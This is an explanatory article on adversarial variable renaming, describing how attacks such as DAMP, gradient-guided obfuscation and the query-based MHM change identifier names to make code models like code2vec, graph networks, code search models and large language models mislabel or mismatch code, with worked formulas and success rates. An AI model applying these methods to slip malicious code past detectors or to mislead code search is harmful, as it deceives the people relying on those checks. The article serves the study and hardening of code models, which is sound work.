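# Adversarial variable renaming: how changing identifier names misleads classifiers of source code

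## How code classifiers read variable names

Adversarial variable renaming is a way to make a code classifier mislabel source code by changing only the variable names. A code classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a program, or part of one, and returns a label, such as a fitting name for a function or a verdict on whether the code is malicious. These models learn from large collections of code written by people, who tend to pick names that describe what a variable is for. Names are therefore good clues to the label, and a model that relies on them does well on ordinary code. However, anyone can change the names without changing what the program does.

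Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*, give a small example. The Java method below (a method is Java's term for a function inside a class) computes a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to `n`, by calling itself:

```
int f(int n) {
  if (n == 0) { return 1; }
  else { return n * f(n-1); }
}
```

The neural network code2vec suggests names for Java methods. For a method that computes a factorial, its first suggestion was `factorial`, with a probability of 47.73%, followed by `fact` and `fac`. Renaming the variable `n` to `total` in all four places where it occurs changed the first suggestion to `getTotal`, which was wrong but had a much higher probability, 84.21%. `factorial` was no longer among the top four suggestions.

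Renaming a variable changes code2vec's internal summary of a method as well as its list of suggestions. Before making a prediction, code2vec turns each method into a code embedding, a vector of numbers that other programs can also use to represent the code. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same direction). The embeddings of the two factorial methods have a cosine similarity of only 0.644, although the methods compute the same thing. In a second example, a method has a loop that runs until a variable `done` becomes true. Misspelling the variable as `don` brought the similarity down to 0.239 and changed the top suggestion to `createMessage`, at 75.07%. Both methods were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often a new name has this large an effect.

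### When renaming leaves a program unchanged

Variable renaming replaces a variable's name with another everywhere that variable occurs. This differs slightly from replacing a word throughout a file, because unrelated variables may share a name. Schäfer, Thies and colleagues (2011) give a workable test in *A Comprehensive Approach to Naming and Accessibility in Refactoring Java Programs*: after the renaming, every name must still refer to the same declaration as before.

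A collision with an existing name can break this rule. Suppose a Java class has a field `x` (a variable that belongs to the object) and a constructor with a parameter `newX` that runs the line `x = newX`. If someone renames the parameter to `x`, the line becomes `x = x`. Both names then refer to the parameter, so the field never receives its value, but the program still compiles. A well-designed renaming tool writes `this.x = x` instead, where `this.x` refers to the field.

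Local variables are easy to rename safely because they appear only inside one method, so a tool can find every occurrence and just has to check that the new name is free there. Fields, methods and classes are harder because code elsewhere may look them up by name while the program runs, which Java calls reflection. *RefaFlex* (Thies and Bodden, 2012) describes a program that fetches a public field with the call `getField("i")`. An ordinary renaming tool misses the name because it is in a string, so the program crashes after the field is renamed to `j`. A worse error occurs when the call asks for an inherited field `j` and someone renames another field of the class to `j`, because the call then fetches the wrong field without crashing. Sometimes the string comes from a configuration file that the tool never opens. In tests on three open-source programs, Thies and Bodden found that 1,358 of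 21,524 automated restructurings, including renamings, would have changed behaviour through reflection even though the standard tools allowed them.

*Modular Capture Avoidance for Program Transformations* (2019) points out a further problem with publicly visible names. Some of the code that calls a public method may belong to users the method's author doesn't know, and no tool can update that code.

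Attackers can avoid nearly all of this by renaming only local variables. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) did so when they attacked code2vec in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, using the model's gradient to choose the new name. They also inserted declarations of unused variables, such as `int upperhexdigits;`, so that the model would process the added names. Both changes preserve the program's behavior as long as the new name does not clash with an existing one, so attackers need no deeper analysis of the program.

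### From source code to a prediction

code2vec is small and old by current standards. Much of the early work on renaming attacks used it, though, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow a single name from one end to the other. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, trained it on about 14 million Java methods from popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each method came with its own label, since its author had already named it. The network had to predict that name from the body.

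First, a parser turns the method into an abstract syntax tree. The inner nodes represent grammatical constructions, such as an assignment or a loop. The leaves hold the words and values in the code, such as variable names, types and numbers. For the statement `x = 7`, the tree has an assignment node on top and two leaves below it, `x` and `7`.

The network does not take in the tree whole. It works from path-contexts, each of which consists of two leaves and the path through the tree that joins them. The path-context for `x = 7` is

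⟨x, (NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr), 7⟩

where the arrows mark steps up and down the tree. Variable names occur only at the two ends. The path in the middle is pure grammar, and renaming a variable never alters it.

Next comes a lookup. The network keeps one table with a vector for every leaf value it knows and another with a vector for every path. Each vector has 128 numbers, random at first, which training adjusts. For path-context number i, the network fetches three vectors (first leaf, path, second leaf) and joins them end to end into one vector cᵢ of 384 numbers. A combining layer then compresses this to 128:

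c̃ᵢ = tanh(W · cᵢ)

W is a learned matrix with 128 rows and 384 columns, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The layer lets the network respond to combinations of names and paths, so the same path can matter a lot with one pair of names and hardly at all with another.

A method usually yields dozens of path-contexts, and the network has to boil them down to one vector. It does so with a weighted average. The weights, called attention weights, come from comparing each combined vector with a single learned vector a, which is the same for all methods:

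αᵢ = exp(c̃ᵢ · a) / Σⱼ exp(c̃ⱼ · a)

The exponentials keep the weights positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. In one of the examples from Alon and colleagues, a method checks whether a list called `elements` contains a given item. The heaviest path-context, with a weight of 0.23, runs from `elements` through the loop and the `if` inside it to the returned value `true`, which is more or less the whole idea of the method in one line. The weighted average itself is the code vector, code2vec's embedding of the method:

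v = Σᵢ αᵢ c̃ᵢ

For the prediction, every method name y that the network can suggest has a learned vector t_y of its own. The probability of y is

q(y) = exp(v · t_y) / Σ_z exp(v · t_z)

with the sum running over all the names z in the label vocabulary. This last step is a softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It can only choose among method names from the training data.

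In the factorial example, renaming `n` to `total` made the network use a different vector in every path-context with the variable at one end. That changed the content of those path-contexts and their attention weights. Because the weights must add up to 1, the unchanged path-contexts also gained or lost weight. Presumably the training data held many methods called `getTotal` with a variable `total` in the body, so the new vector pushed v towards that label. Alon and colleagues had listed this weakness among their model's limitations. They had trained it on highly rated projects, where variable names are usually good, and its predictions are usually less accurate when names are uninformative or adversarial.

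The lookup table treats each name as one indivisible symbol. `newArray` and `oldArray` have separate vectors with no built-in connection, as do `done` and `don`. The table is also finite. code2vec's data preparation script, *preprocess.sh*, keeps up to 1,301,136 leaf values, 911,417 paths and 261,245 method names. A variable name outside the table gets the vector of a catch-all symbol, UNK ("unknown"). Changing a name to random letters therefore usually just removes a clue, because the new name will almost always become UNK, whereas changing it to a real but misplaced word such as `total` adds evidence for the wrong answer, because that word has its own vector.

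### How much of the input one renaming touches

A variable typically occurs several times in a method, and each occurrence forms pairs with all the other leaves. Take a tree with L leaves, of which m are the variable. There are C(L,2) = L(L−1)/2 pairs of leaves in total, and C(L−m,2) of them leave the variable out. One renaming therefore changes

C(L,2) − C(L−m,2)

pairs. With 20 leaves and 6 occurrences, that is 190 − 91 = 99. The variable makes up 30% of the leaves but touches 52% of the pairs. In the factorial method, counting every type, name and number as a leaf gives 11 leaves, 4 of them `n`, so the change to `total` reached 34 of 55 pairs, or 62%. A variable that occurs just once among 20 leaves would touch 19 pairs of the 190.

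Inserting an unused variable adds new pairs without changing the existing ones. The declaration `int upperhexdigits;` adds two leaves, a type and a name. In a method that had 20 leaves, this adds 41 pairs to the original 190, and 21 of the new pairs have the new name at one end. The insertion affects the prediction through what the new pairs contribute and through the attention weight they take from the old ones.

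In practice code2vec does not use every pair, so the real shares differ from these. The settings in *preprocess.sh* impose three limits:

- A path may have at most 8 steps.
- Its width may be at most 2. Width is the distance between the two branches that the path joins, counted in positions under the node where they meet. A leaf in the first statement of a block can pair with one in the third statement, but not with one in the fourth.
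- A method contributes at most 200 path-contexts. When there are more, the model works with a random sample. Without the other two limits, a method with 21 leaves would already exceed the cap, at 210 pairs. Alon and colleagues tried 300 and saw no improvement.

These limits can raise or lower a variable's share of the pairs. A variable that occurs only within a few neighbouring lines keeps most of its pairs while distant pairs elsewhere drop out, so its share rises. A variable declared at the top of a method and used only at the bottom loses pairs. Later users of code2vec have described the limits differently. *On using distributed representations of source code* (2021) gives the default width as 3. *On the Impact of Multiple Source Code Representations on Software Engineering Tasks* (2021) keeps the value 2 but measures width between leaves numbered in sequence, which is much stricter. The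 same renaming can therefore change different shares of the input in two studies described as using code2vec. A variable's share of the pairs is also only a rough guide to its influence, since the attention weights may be concentrated almost entirely on a handful of pairs.

### Transformers, and classifiers built on embeddings

Most newer models of code, including the early example CodeBERT, are transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes code as a sequence of tokens and usually splits names into subword tokens, so `upperhexdigits` might become `upper`, `hex` and `digits`, depending on the model. An unfamiliar name therefore seldom becomes a single UNK symbol, and `newArray` and `oldArray` may well share a piece. Renaming a variable changes the tokens at each of its occurrences. Each layer of the network then recalculates every token's vector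 from those of other tokens, so the change spreads to the whole sequence in a model like CodeBERT, and to everything after the first occurrence in a model that processes code strictly from left to right. There is no equivalent of the leaf-pair count to show that part of the input stays unchanged.

Most people want a classifier that can predict more than method names. One way to get other labels is to keep the trained network as it is and pass its embeddings to a second, simpler model. Compton and colleagues did this with whole Java classes: they computed a code vector for each method, merged the vectors into one per class, and trained standard classifiers from the WEKA toolkit on the result. Another way is to change what the network predicts. *On using distributed representations of source code* describes a version of code2vec for C programs that predicts "vulnerable" or "safe" instead of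 a method name. With transformers, the usual method is to add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples.

In the two-stage arrangement, the second model receives only the embedding, not the code. If renaming a variable changes the embedding, the second model cannot distinguish the renamed program from a different program. The label changes only if the new embedding crosses the model's boundary between classes, and two embeddings with a similarity of 0.644 may or may not be on opposite sides of it.

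### The terms of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, without changing its correct label, so that the model gets it wrong. In a photograph, an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Any change to a program's code is visible to a reader, so the attacker keeps the program's behaviour the same instead. Yefet and colleagues defined the task as taking a program that the model labels correctly and finding an equivalent program that it labels wrongly. They wanted the two programs to differ as little as possible, so they limited themselves to renaming or adding a single variable.

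A non-targeted attack tries to make the classifier give any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to make it give one the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder because most new names that cause an error do not produce the chosen label. The factorial example would count as non-targeted because nobody set out to get `getTotal`. The distinction disappears when a classifier has only two labels, since a malware detector that mislabels malicious code can only label it "benign".

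Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to small changes in the input. A black-box attack uses only the outputs. Yefet and colleagues note that an attacker without access to the internals can still use a white-box attack by querying the model many times, training an imitation on its outputs, attacking the imitation, and trying the resulting programs on the original.

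Robustness is the share of attacked examples on which the attack fails, and the attack success rate is 100% minus that. If an attack changes the prediction for 30 programs out of 100, its success rate is 30% and the model's robustness is 70%. Both figures apply only to a particular attack with a particular budget. A model whose prediction stays the same under a hundred random names per variable may still change it for a single name computed from its gradients.

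## Attacks that choose a name from the model's gradient

DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), an attack by Yefet and colleagues, uses one calculation to score every name in code2vec's table by how much it should help the attacker. It then tries only the few names with the best scores. This takes far fewer trials than picking names at random, since the table holds more than a million names and each trial means running the model again.

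Training a network requires a loss J(θ, c, y), a number that is large when a model with weights θ gives the correct label y of program c a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and training takes many small steps in that direction. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and changes the program instead, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

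### From a gradient to a name

This approach suits images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but code2vec receives a variable name as a row number in the lookup table. There are no rows between 5,012 and 5,013, so the derivative with respect to the row number is zero almost everywhere.

Yefet and colleagues get around this by writing the lookup as a multiplication. They represent the name as a one-hot vector v̄, which has one entry for every name in the vocabulary, with 1 for the current name and 0 for all others. Multiplying v̄ by the table gives the same row as the lookup. But the entries of v̄ can vary continuously, so the loss has a derivative with respect to each of them.

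In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label y_bad and computes

v′ = v̄ − η · ∇J(θ, c, y_bad)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to v̄ and η is the step size. The minus sign lowers the loss for the wrong label, which makes that label more probable. A non-targeted attack uses the correct label y and the opposite sign:

v′ = v̄ + η · ∇J(θ, c, y)

This makes the correct label less probable.

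The new vector v′ is no longer one-hot, so it doesn't correspond to a single name that could be used in the program. DAMP therefore chooses the name with the largest entry in v′ (the argmax). If η is large enough, the 1 that v̄ had for the original name doesn't affect this choice, and DAMP chooses the name with the most negative gradient entry in a targeted attack, or the most positive one in a non-targeted attack.

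These entries work as scores because of the chain rule. Let eⱼ be the table's vector for name j, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's vector, summed over every place the variable occurs. The gradient entry for name j is then eⱼ · g. Replacing name i with name j changes the vector by eⱼ − eᵢ, so the loss should change by about (eⱼ − eᵢ) · g. The attacker computes g once and multiplies the whole table by it, which scores a million names with little more computation than one training step.

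A simpler method would move the variable's vector slightly along the gradient and then look up the nearest name. Yefet and colleagues decided against it because the nearest name may lie in a different direction from the step.

### A toy case with four candidate names

The scores are only approximate, because g describes the slope of the loss at the current name and other names may be far away. A made-up classifier small enough to calculate by hand shows the effect. It has two labels, `sort` and `contains`, and its input is a single variable whose vector has two numbers, a and b. It computes

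s = 2·tanh(b) − 2·tanh(a)

and gives `contains` the probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

The variable's current name is `array`, with the vector (1, 0). This gives s = −1.52, so `contains` has a probability of 18% and the classifier answers `sort`. The attacker wants `contains`, so the loss is J = −log P(`contains`). Its two derivatives are

∂J/∂a = 2 · P(`sort`) · (1 − tanh²(a)) = 2 · 0.82 · 0.42 = 0.69

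∂J/∂b = −2 · P(`sort`) · (1 − tanh²(b)) = −2 · 0.82 · 1 = −1.64

so g = (0.69, −1.64). Multiplying each candidate's vector by g gives its gradient entry. Lower is better for the attacker.

| New name | Vector | Gradient entry | Probability of `contains` after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| `match` | (3, 2) | −1.2 | 48% |
| `found` | (−1, 0) | −0.7 | 82% |
| `items` | (2, 0) | 1.4 | 13% |
| `total` | (1, −1) | 2.3 | 5% |

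The gradient ranks `match` first, but after that renaming the classifier still predicts `sort`, by 52% to 48%. The gradient overestimates the effect because tanh flattens out. Based on the slope at `array`, raising b from 0 to 2 should add 2 to tanh(b), but it adds only 0.96. The vector of `found` is closer to that of `array`, so the estimate is more accurate for `found`, and renaming to it changes the prediction.

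DAMP deals with such errors by trying several names and checking each one on the real model. It runs a breadth-first search, with width and depth both set to 2 for code2vec. DAMP first tries the two best-scoring names for the chosen variable. If neither produces the wanted label, it computes a new gradient at each of them and tries the two best names from each, which makes six names at most. It also checks that a new name doesn't collide with an existing variable. The search takes a few seconds at most.

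The attack can fail because a neural network's loss has many local optima where a step-by-step search can get stuck. For some methods and target labels, there may also be no name that works. A wider or deeper search would succeed more often, which would lower the robustness figures below.

For unused-variable insertion, DAMP declares a variable with a random name at the end of the method, then renames it as it would an existing variable. In preliminary tests, other positions in the method worked about as well.

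### A sorting method that becomes `contains`

One of the paper's examples is a Java method that sorts an array by swapping neighbouring elements. code2vec labels it `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. DAMP renames the variable `array` to `ttypes` in all nine places it occurs. For example, the condition for swapping two neighbours changes from `array[j] > array[j+1]` to `ttypes[j] > ttypes[j+1]`.

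The method still sorts, but code2vec now labels it `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%. The name `mstyleids` instead gives `get` (99.99%), and `possiblematches` gives `indexOf` (86.99%). Yefet and colleagues picked the target labels arbitrarily before they ran the search.

Some of the names make sense as clues. A list called `possiblematches` would fit a method that looks for something, and in another example `orderedlist` changes a counting method's label to `sort`. The connection between `ttypes` and `contains` is hard to see. A name can also have the same effect in different positions. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the sorting method changes its label to `escape`. A method that checks whether a list contains an item also gets the label `escape` when its loop variable is renamed to `upperhexdigits`.

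Adding the declaration `int introsorter = 0;` to a method that reverses an array, or to one that finds the position of an item, makes code2vec label either method `sort` with a probability of 100%. Introsort is a sorting algorithm, so the name probably occurs mostly in sorting code. An attacker could reuse such a line without computing anything. But with few exceptions, a change that worked on one method did not work on others.

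### How often the attack succeeds on code2vec

Yefet and colleagues measured success on Java-large, a dataset of more than 16 million methods from 9,500 popular GitHub projects, and reserved 300 of those projects for testing. They attacked a code2vec model that its original developers had trained. They excluded methods without local variables or parameters, which have nothing to rename, and methods that code2vec had labelled incorrectly. Accuracy before the attack was therefore 100%, and the attack caused every wrong label afterwards.

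Non-targeted renaming guided by the gradient left code2vec 6.00% robust, meaning that it changed 94% of the model's correct predictions. When Yefet and colleagues instead chose names at random from the vocabulary, with the same number of tries, the model was 34.10% robust. The gradient therefore raised the success rate substantially, from 66% to 94%, but anyone who can run the model a few times can exploit most of its weakness without the gradient.

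Inserting an unused variable was less effective, leaving the model 21.83% robust with DAMP and 54.90% robust with random names. Yefet and colleagues suggest this is because an insertion affects only a small part of the input. An added declaration leaves all of a method's original leaf pairs in place, which is consistent with their explanation.

They also tried a baseline that uses only word counts. For a name v and a target label y_bad, it computes

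(occurrences of v in methods labelled y_bad) / (all occurrences of v)

over the training data, and it picks the names with the highest share. In the non-targeted test this frequency baseline did worse than random names, leaving code2vec 53.53% robust. One possible reason is that the formula favours rare names. A name that occurs once in the training data, in a method with the right label, gets a perfect score, although the model has hardly had a chance to learn anything from it.

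The baseline did much better in targeted attacks. Yefet and colleagues drew ten target labels at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data. The table gives code2vec's robustness for each label. "Label as name" means renaming the variable to the target label or to names with similar vectors.

| Target label | Renaming: label as name | Renaming: frequency baseline | Renaming: DAMP | Insertion: DAMP |
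|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 72.79% | 9.01% | 10.39% | 22.65% |
| `init` | 84.47% | 74.33% | 48.44% | 87.62% |
| `run` | 95.11% | 40.92% | 51.52% | 77.63% |
| `load` | 86.75% | 85.46% | 55.65% | 86.65% |
| `remove` | 84.94% | 84.83% | 63.15% | 80.02% |
| `add` | 92.88% | 86.72% | 68.60% | 93.75% |
| `value` | 99.77% | 71.81% | 76.75% | 98.33% |
| `size` | 99.47% | 77.91% | 78.27% | 95.96% |
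| `isEmpty` | 88.61% | 98.11% | 79.04% | 87.63% |
| `clear` | 89.56% | 89.00% | 82.80% | 97.89% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 89%" for targeted attacks, but only attacks targeting the label `mergeFrom` reached that rate. The success rate for the other nine labels ranges from about 17% to 52%, and the average over all ten is 39%. `mergeFrom` is probably a special case because Google's Protocol Buffers tool generates Java methods with this name in bulk, and they tend to contain the same variable names.

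The frequency baseline beat DAMP on four of the ten labels: `mergeFrom`, `run`, `value` and `size`. Its lead was small except on `run`, where it succeeded 59% of the time against DAMP's 48%. DAMP's leads were mostly larger, including almost 30 percentage points on `load`, and it was also ahead on eight of the ten labels when inserting unused variables. But the baseline needs only a count of names in public code, not access to the model's weights. For some labels, an attacker who knows which words go with which label can do as well as one who has the gradients.

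### Attacking models that look for the wrong variable

Yefet and colleagues also attacked two models that perform a very different task, variable misuse. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) introduced this task in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* as a way to find a common kind of bug, in which a programmer types the name of one variable but means another. They remove one use of a variable from a program, and the model must fill the empty slot with the right variable, chosen from all those that are available at that point and have a suitable type. If its choice differs from what the programmer wrote, there may be a bug.

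Allamanis and colleagues found one such bug in RavenDB, an open-source database. A test stored an object in the variable `clazz` and checked that it wasn't null. It then stored a second object in `first` but checked `clazz` again. The code compiled because both variables had suitable types. The model predicted `first`, and the project fixed the mistake after the researchers reported it.

Their model is a gated graph neural network, or GGNN. It represents a program as a graph, with a node for every token and every grammatical construction. Edges connect neighbouring tokens, parents and children in the syntax tree, and places where the program reads or writes the same variable. Each node starts with a vector computed from its name and type. In every round, the model updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, so after eight rounds it depends on nodes up to eight edges away.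 To fill a slot, the model adds one node for each candidate variable and connects it as if that variable stood in the slot. A final layer scores the candidates, and the model picks the one with the highest score. It picked the correct variable 85.5% of the time.

Because vectors spread through the graph in this way, a name in one part of a file can affect the model's choice in another. Yefet and colleagues exploited this by renaming a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong one they wanted the model to choose. In one C# example, a model correctly fills a slot in the method `Equals` with `DestinationType`. After they renamed the variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method, the model chose `SourceType`. The renamed program is still correct, and a bug appears only if someone accepts the model's suggestion, although the paper describes this as introducing a real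 bug.

The name is strange because these models build a name's vector from its characters and have no table of whole names. DAMP therefore computes the gradient with respect to each character and can assemble any string. It produces names such as `chzuzb` and `ebwhajqa`, whereas the names it finds for code2vec all come from real code.

The test data came from 29 popular C# projects, with two to five candidates for each slot. Yefet and colleagues attacked a GGNN and a newer graph network, GNN-FiLM, in which the information passed along an edge depends on the nodes at both ends. Robustness to non-targeted attacks was 57.99% for the GGNN and 83.55% for GNN-FiLM, although DAMP took up to ten gradient steps against GNN-FiLM and only three against the GGNN. Robustness to targeted attacks was close to this, at 69.00% and 87.62%, as one would expect with so few wrong answers to choose from.

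Both models held up much better than code2vec. Yefet and colleagues suggest that code2vec may be more vulnerable because it is a shallower network, has to choose among about 200,000 labels, and has some 350 million weights, compared with 1.6 to 11.5 million in the graph networks. They did not test these explanations separately. The attack was also harder by design, because it could only rename a variable that was not among the answers.

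The gradient helped the attack more against the GGNN than against code2vec. With the same number of tries, random character changes fooled the GGNN less than 4% of the time (96.24% robustness), while DAMP fooled it 42% of the time. A test with random names alone would have suggested that renaming almost never fools the GGNN.

### Adding other changes to the program

DAMP changes a single name, whereas Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, let the attacker make a sequence of changes of different kinds. They mainly wanted to train more robust models, and needed a strong attack to train against.

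Their method first applies a change to the program, leaving a hole for each new name. For example, renaming the variables in `if (x > 0) y = false` gives `if (□₁ > 0) □₂ = false`. The attacker then fills the holes using a version of DAMP's gradient step. The attacker puts a temporary symbol in each hole, averages the gradient over all the places where that symbol occurs, and replaces the symbol with the token that has the largest entry in the averaged gradient. Different holes must get different names. To reduce computation, the attack takes one gradient step and uses only the top token, so it searches less thoroughly than DAMP did on code2vec.

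An attacker can't use a gradient to choose between kinds of change, because there is no halfway point between renaming a parameter and adding a line. The attacker has to try them one by one and keep whichever raises the loss most. With eight kinds of change and sequences of five, each program has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried only ten random sequences per program and found that trying more helped little.

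The two models tested predict a method's name piece by piece, so `indexOfTarget` counts as several subtokens. One is a standard sequence-to-sequence network (seq2seq), which reads code as a list of tokens. The other is code2seq, a successor to code2vec that also uses paths through the syntax tree. Both are measured by F1 score, which is high when a model predicts most of the correct subtokens and few wrong ones. Before any attack, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq 41.4 on a set of Java methods. The table shows how many points each kind of change lowered the score, first with a random name in the hole and then with a name chosen using the gradient.

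| Change | seq2seq: random | seq2seq: gradient | code2seq: random | code2seq: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Add code that never runs | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the method in error handling | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
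| Rewrite `true` or `false` as a comparison | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a loop once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Renaming a local variable did little damage here, and adding text did more, the reverse of what happened with code2vec. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues renamed one random variable, which might occur only once or twice. They also averaged over all methods, including those the model already got wrong, while Yefet and colleagues counted only predictions that were initially correct. Both of the newer models split names into subtokens, so an unusual name is less likely to have its own vector.

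The print statement had the largest effect on code2seq, but including it is questionable. A program that prints an extra line does not behave exactly as before, and the printed text can also be a fair description of the code. In the paper's opening example, adding the messages "Begin search" and "Found" to a method changes the prediction from `indexOfTarget` to `search`, which is a plausible name for the method.

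When the attacker could choose the most damaging of the eight changes for each method, seq2seq's score fell from 37.8 to 23.3. With sequences of five changes, it fell to 11.5. In four of eight combinations of model and dataset, a single change with a name from the gradient lowered the score more than five changes with random names.

### Choosing the place and the name together

Ramakrishnan and colleagues optimised the new name, but they picked the variable to rename at random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, used the gradient for both choices. They treat a program P as a list of tokens and write the altered program as

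P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

The vector z has one entry per token, which is 1 if the attacker changes that token and 0 otherwise. All occurrences of a variable change together. For each token, u contains a one-hot vector for its replacement. The attacker looks for the z and u that mislead the classifier most while changing at most k places, where a place is a name to replace or a spot for new text.

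Because z and u contain only zeros and ones, the attack again has no gradient to follow directly. Srikant and colleagues let the entries take any value between 0 and 1, improve them in small steps, and correct them after each step to keep them within the limits. At the end they treat the fractions as probabilities and sample from them to get definite choices. They tried improving z and u together and also in turns, first the places with the names held fixed, then the names with the places held fixed. Taking turns needed three rounds, compared with ten for the joint version, and did about as well or better.

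They also added randomized smoothing. The loss can jump sharply between neighbouring points, so the slope at a single point may be a poor guide to how the loss changes nearby. They therefore averaged the loss over ten points close to the current one and followed the gradient of the average.

The tests used a seq2seq model and 2,800 Python functions whose names the model had predicted perfectly. The success rate here is the share of correctly predicted name pieces that the attack turned into wrong ones, so it isn't comparable with DAMP's, which counts whole predictions.

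| Attack | One place | Five places |
|---|---|---|
| Random places, names from the gradient (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Places and names in turns | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Places and names in turns, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

Choosing the place well raised the success rate by 3 to 6 percentage points, and smoothing added another 7 to 8. On 2,300 Java functions, the choice of place made almost no difference when the attacker could change five places (33.41% against 33.16%), but smoothing still raised the success rate to 40.53%. Smoothing therefore contributed more than the paper's main idea, the choice of place.

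One of their examples is a short Python function that copies its arguments into an object. The model correctly predicts the function's name, `call`. Renaming a randomly picked variable from `key` to `save` doesn't change the prediction. With the improved choice of place, the attack renames a different variable, `a`, to `copies`, but the prediction still doesn't change. With smoothing, the attack renames `a` to `datetime`, and the model predicts `create`.

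Srikant and colleagues also report that choosing both places and names at random had a success rate of 0.00%. This is surprising because Ramakrishnan and colleagues, using the same collection of Python code, found that random names lowered a seq2seq model's F1 score from 34.3 to 29.3. Their attacker could pick the most damaging kind of change for each function, which may explain some of the gap.

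The success rates don't show how much variable renaming contributes, because the attacker could also rename fields, rewrite `true` and `false`, and add print statements or code that never runs. Srikant and colleagues also trained a model on code in which placeholders had replaced all variable and parameter names. Their strongest attack succeeded about as often against this model as before (31.43% when it changed one place in the code), which suggests that the other changes matter a good deal.

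### The same calculation on newer models

Researchers have since used gradients against many other kinds of code model. The literature review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) lists attacks on models that summarise code, generate it or compare compiled programs. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code search. A code search model turns the query and each piece of code into vectors, then returns the pieces whose vectors are closest to the query's. The attacker tries to make an unrelated piece of code appear among the results.

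The method scores the replacement of token t with token t′ using the formula from the toy case, (e_t′ − e_t) · g. Here g is the gradient of the similarity between code and query, again summed over all occurrences. Wang and colleagues add a bonus for tokens that resemble a word in the query, and they keep the original naming style, such as underscores between words. The attack repeats this for five rounds and keeps the best version. It can rename several identifiers in the same piece of code, including the function's own name, whereas DAMP changes only one variable. The researchers check that the altered code still parses, but code elsewhere that calls a renamed function can break.

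In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the code writes a table to a file. The attack renames the function `write_fits` to `load_fast` and renames the variables to match. The code's similarity to the query rises from 0.26 to 0.68 in CodeT5+, the small model that supplied the gradients. It rises from 0.02 to 0.47 in Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times larger and whose gradients the attack did not use.

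Wang and colleagues adapted DAMP to code search and compared it with their own attack on 1,000 pairs of queries and code. DAMP had direct access to OASIS, the model under attack, and raised the similarity between query and code by 0.10 on average. Their own attack chose names using CodeT5+ and still raised the similarity in OASIS by 0.19, in a little over half the computing time.

The gradient accounts for only part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues removed it and chose tokens only for their similarity to the query, the average gain fell from 0.39 to 0.31 on CodeT5+ and from 0.39 to 0.35 on Nomic-embed-code. Choosing words associated with the desired answer achieves a lot by itself, as it did in the frequency baseline on code2vec.

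Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their examples transferred from one graph network to another. In the code search tests, programs that DAMP had altered to fool OASIS also raised the similarity computed by three other models, by 0.11 to 0.16. These findings don't contradict each other, because raising a similarity is easier than changing a label. Wang and colleagues don't know why the names transfer so well, but suggest that the models may have learned from much of the same code.

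The attack also misled large language models. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of a function and asked them to pick the matching function from a set of candidates. After the attack renamed identifiers in two of the wrong candidates, accuracy on C++ code fell from 92% to 70% for GPT-5.4-mini and to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker did not need either model's gradients, because the names came from CodeT5+, a 110-million-parameter model that is free to download.

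## Attacks that search for a name by querying the model

Companies usually run their models on their own servers, where outsiders can't see the weights and so can't compute a gradient. Black-box attacks don't need a gradient, but the main renaming attacks of this kind all need the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The attacker uses it to check whether a new name has brought the model closer to a mistake. As published, none of these attacks would work on a service that returns only a label.

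The attacker must decide which new names to consider and how to search through them. Trying every combination is impractical. If a function has five variables and each has 30 candidate names plus the option of keeping its original name, there are 31⁵ combinations, or more than 28 million. Each attempt requires a query, and the model's owner may charge for queries or become suspicious of someone who sends thousands of nearly identical programs.

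### Random names and a rule for accepting them

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack called MHM, for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier. In each round, MHM picks one of the variables or functions that the program defines, picks a new name from a random sample of the vocabulary, and queries the model with the renamed program. It then uses a simple rule to determine whether to keep the change.

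Let C(x)[y] be the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for the current program x, and let x′ be the renamed program. MHM accepts the renaming with probability

α = min{1, (1 − C(x′)[y]) / (1 − C(x)[y])}

The fraction is the total probability of all the wrong labels after the renaming divided by the total before it. MHM always accepts a renaming that raises this total and may accept one that lowers it; the smaller the drop, the more likely it is to do so.

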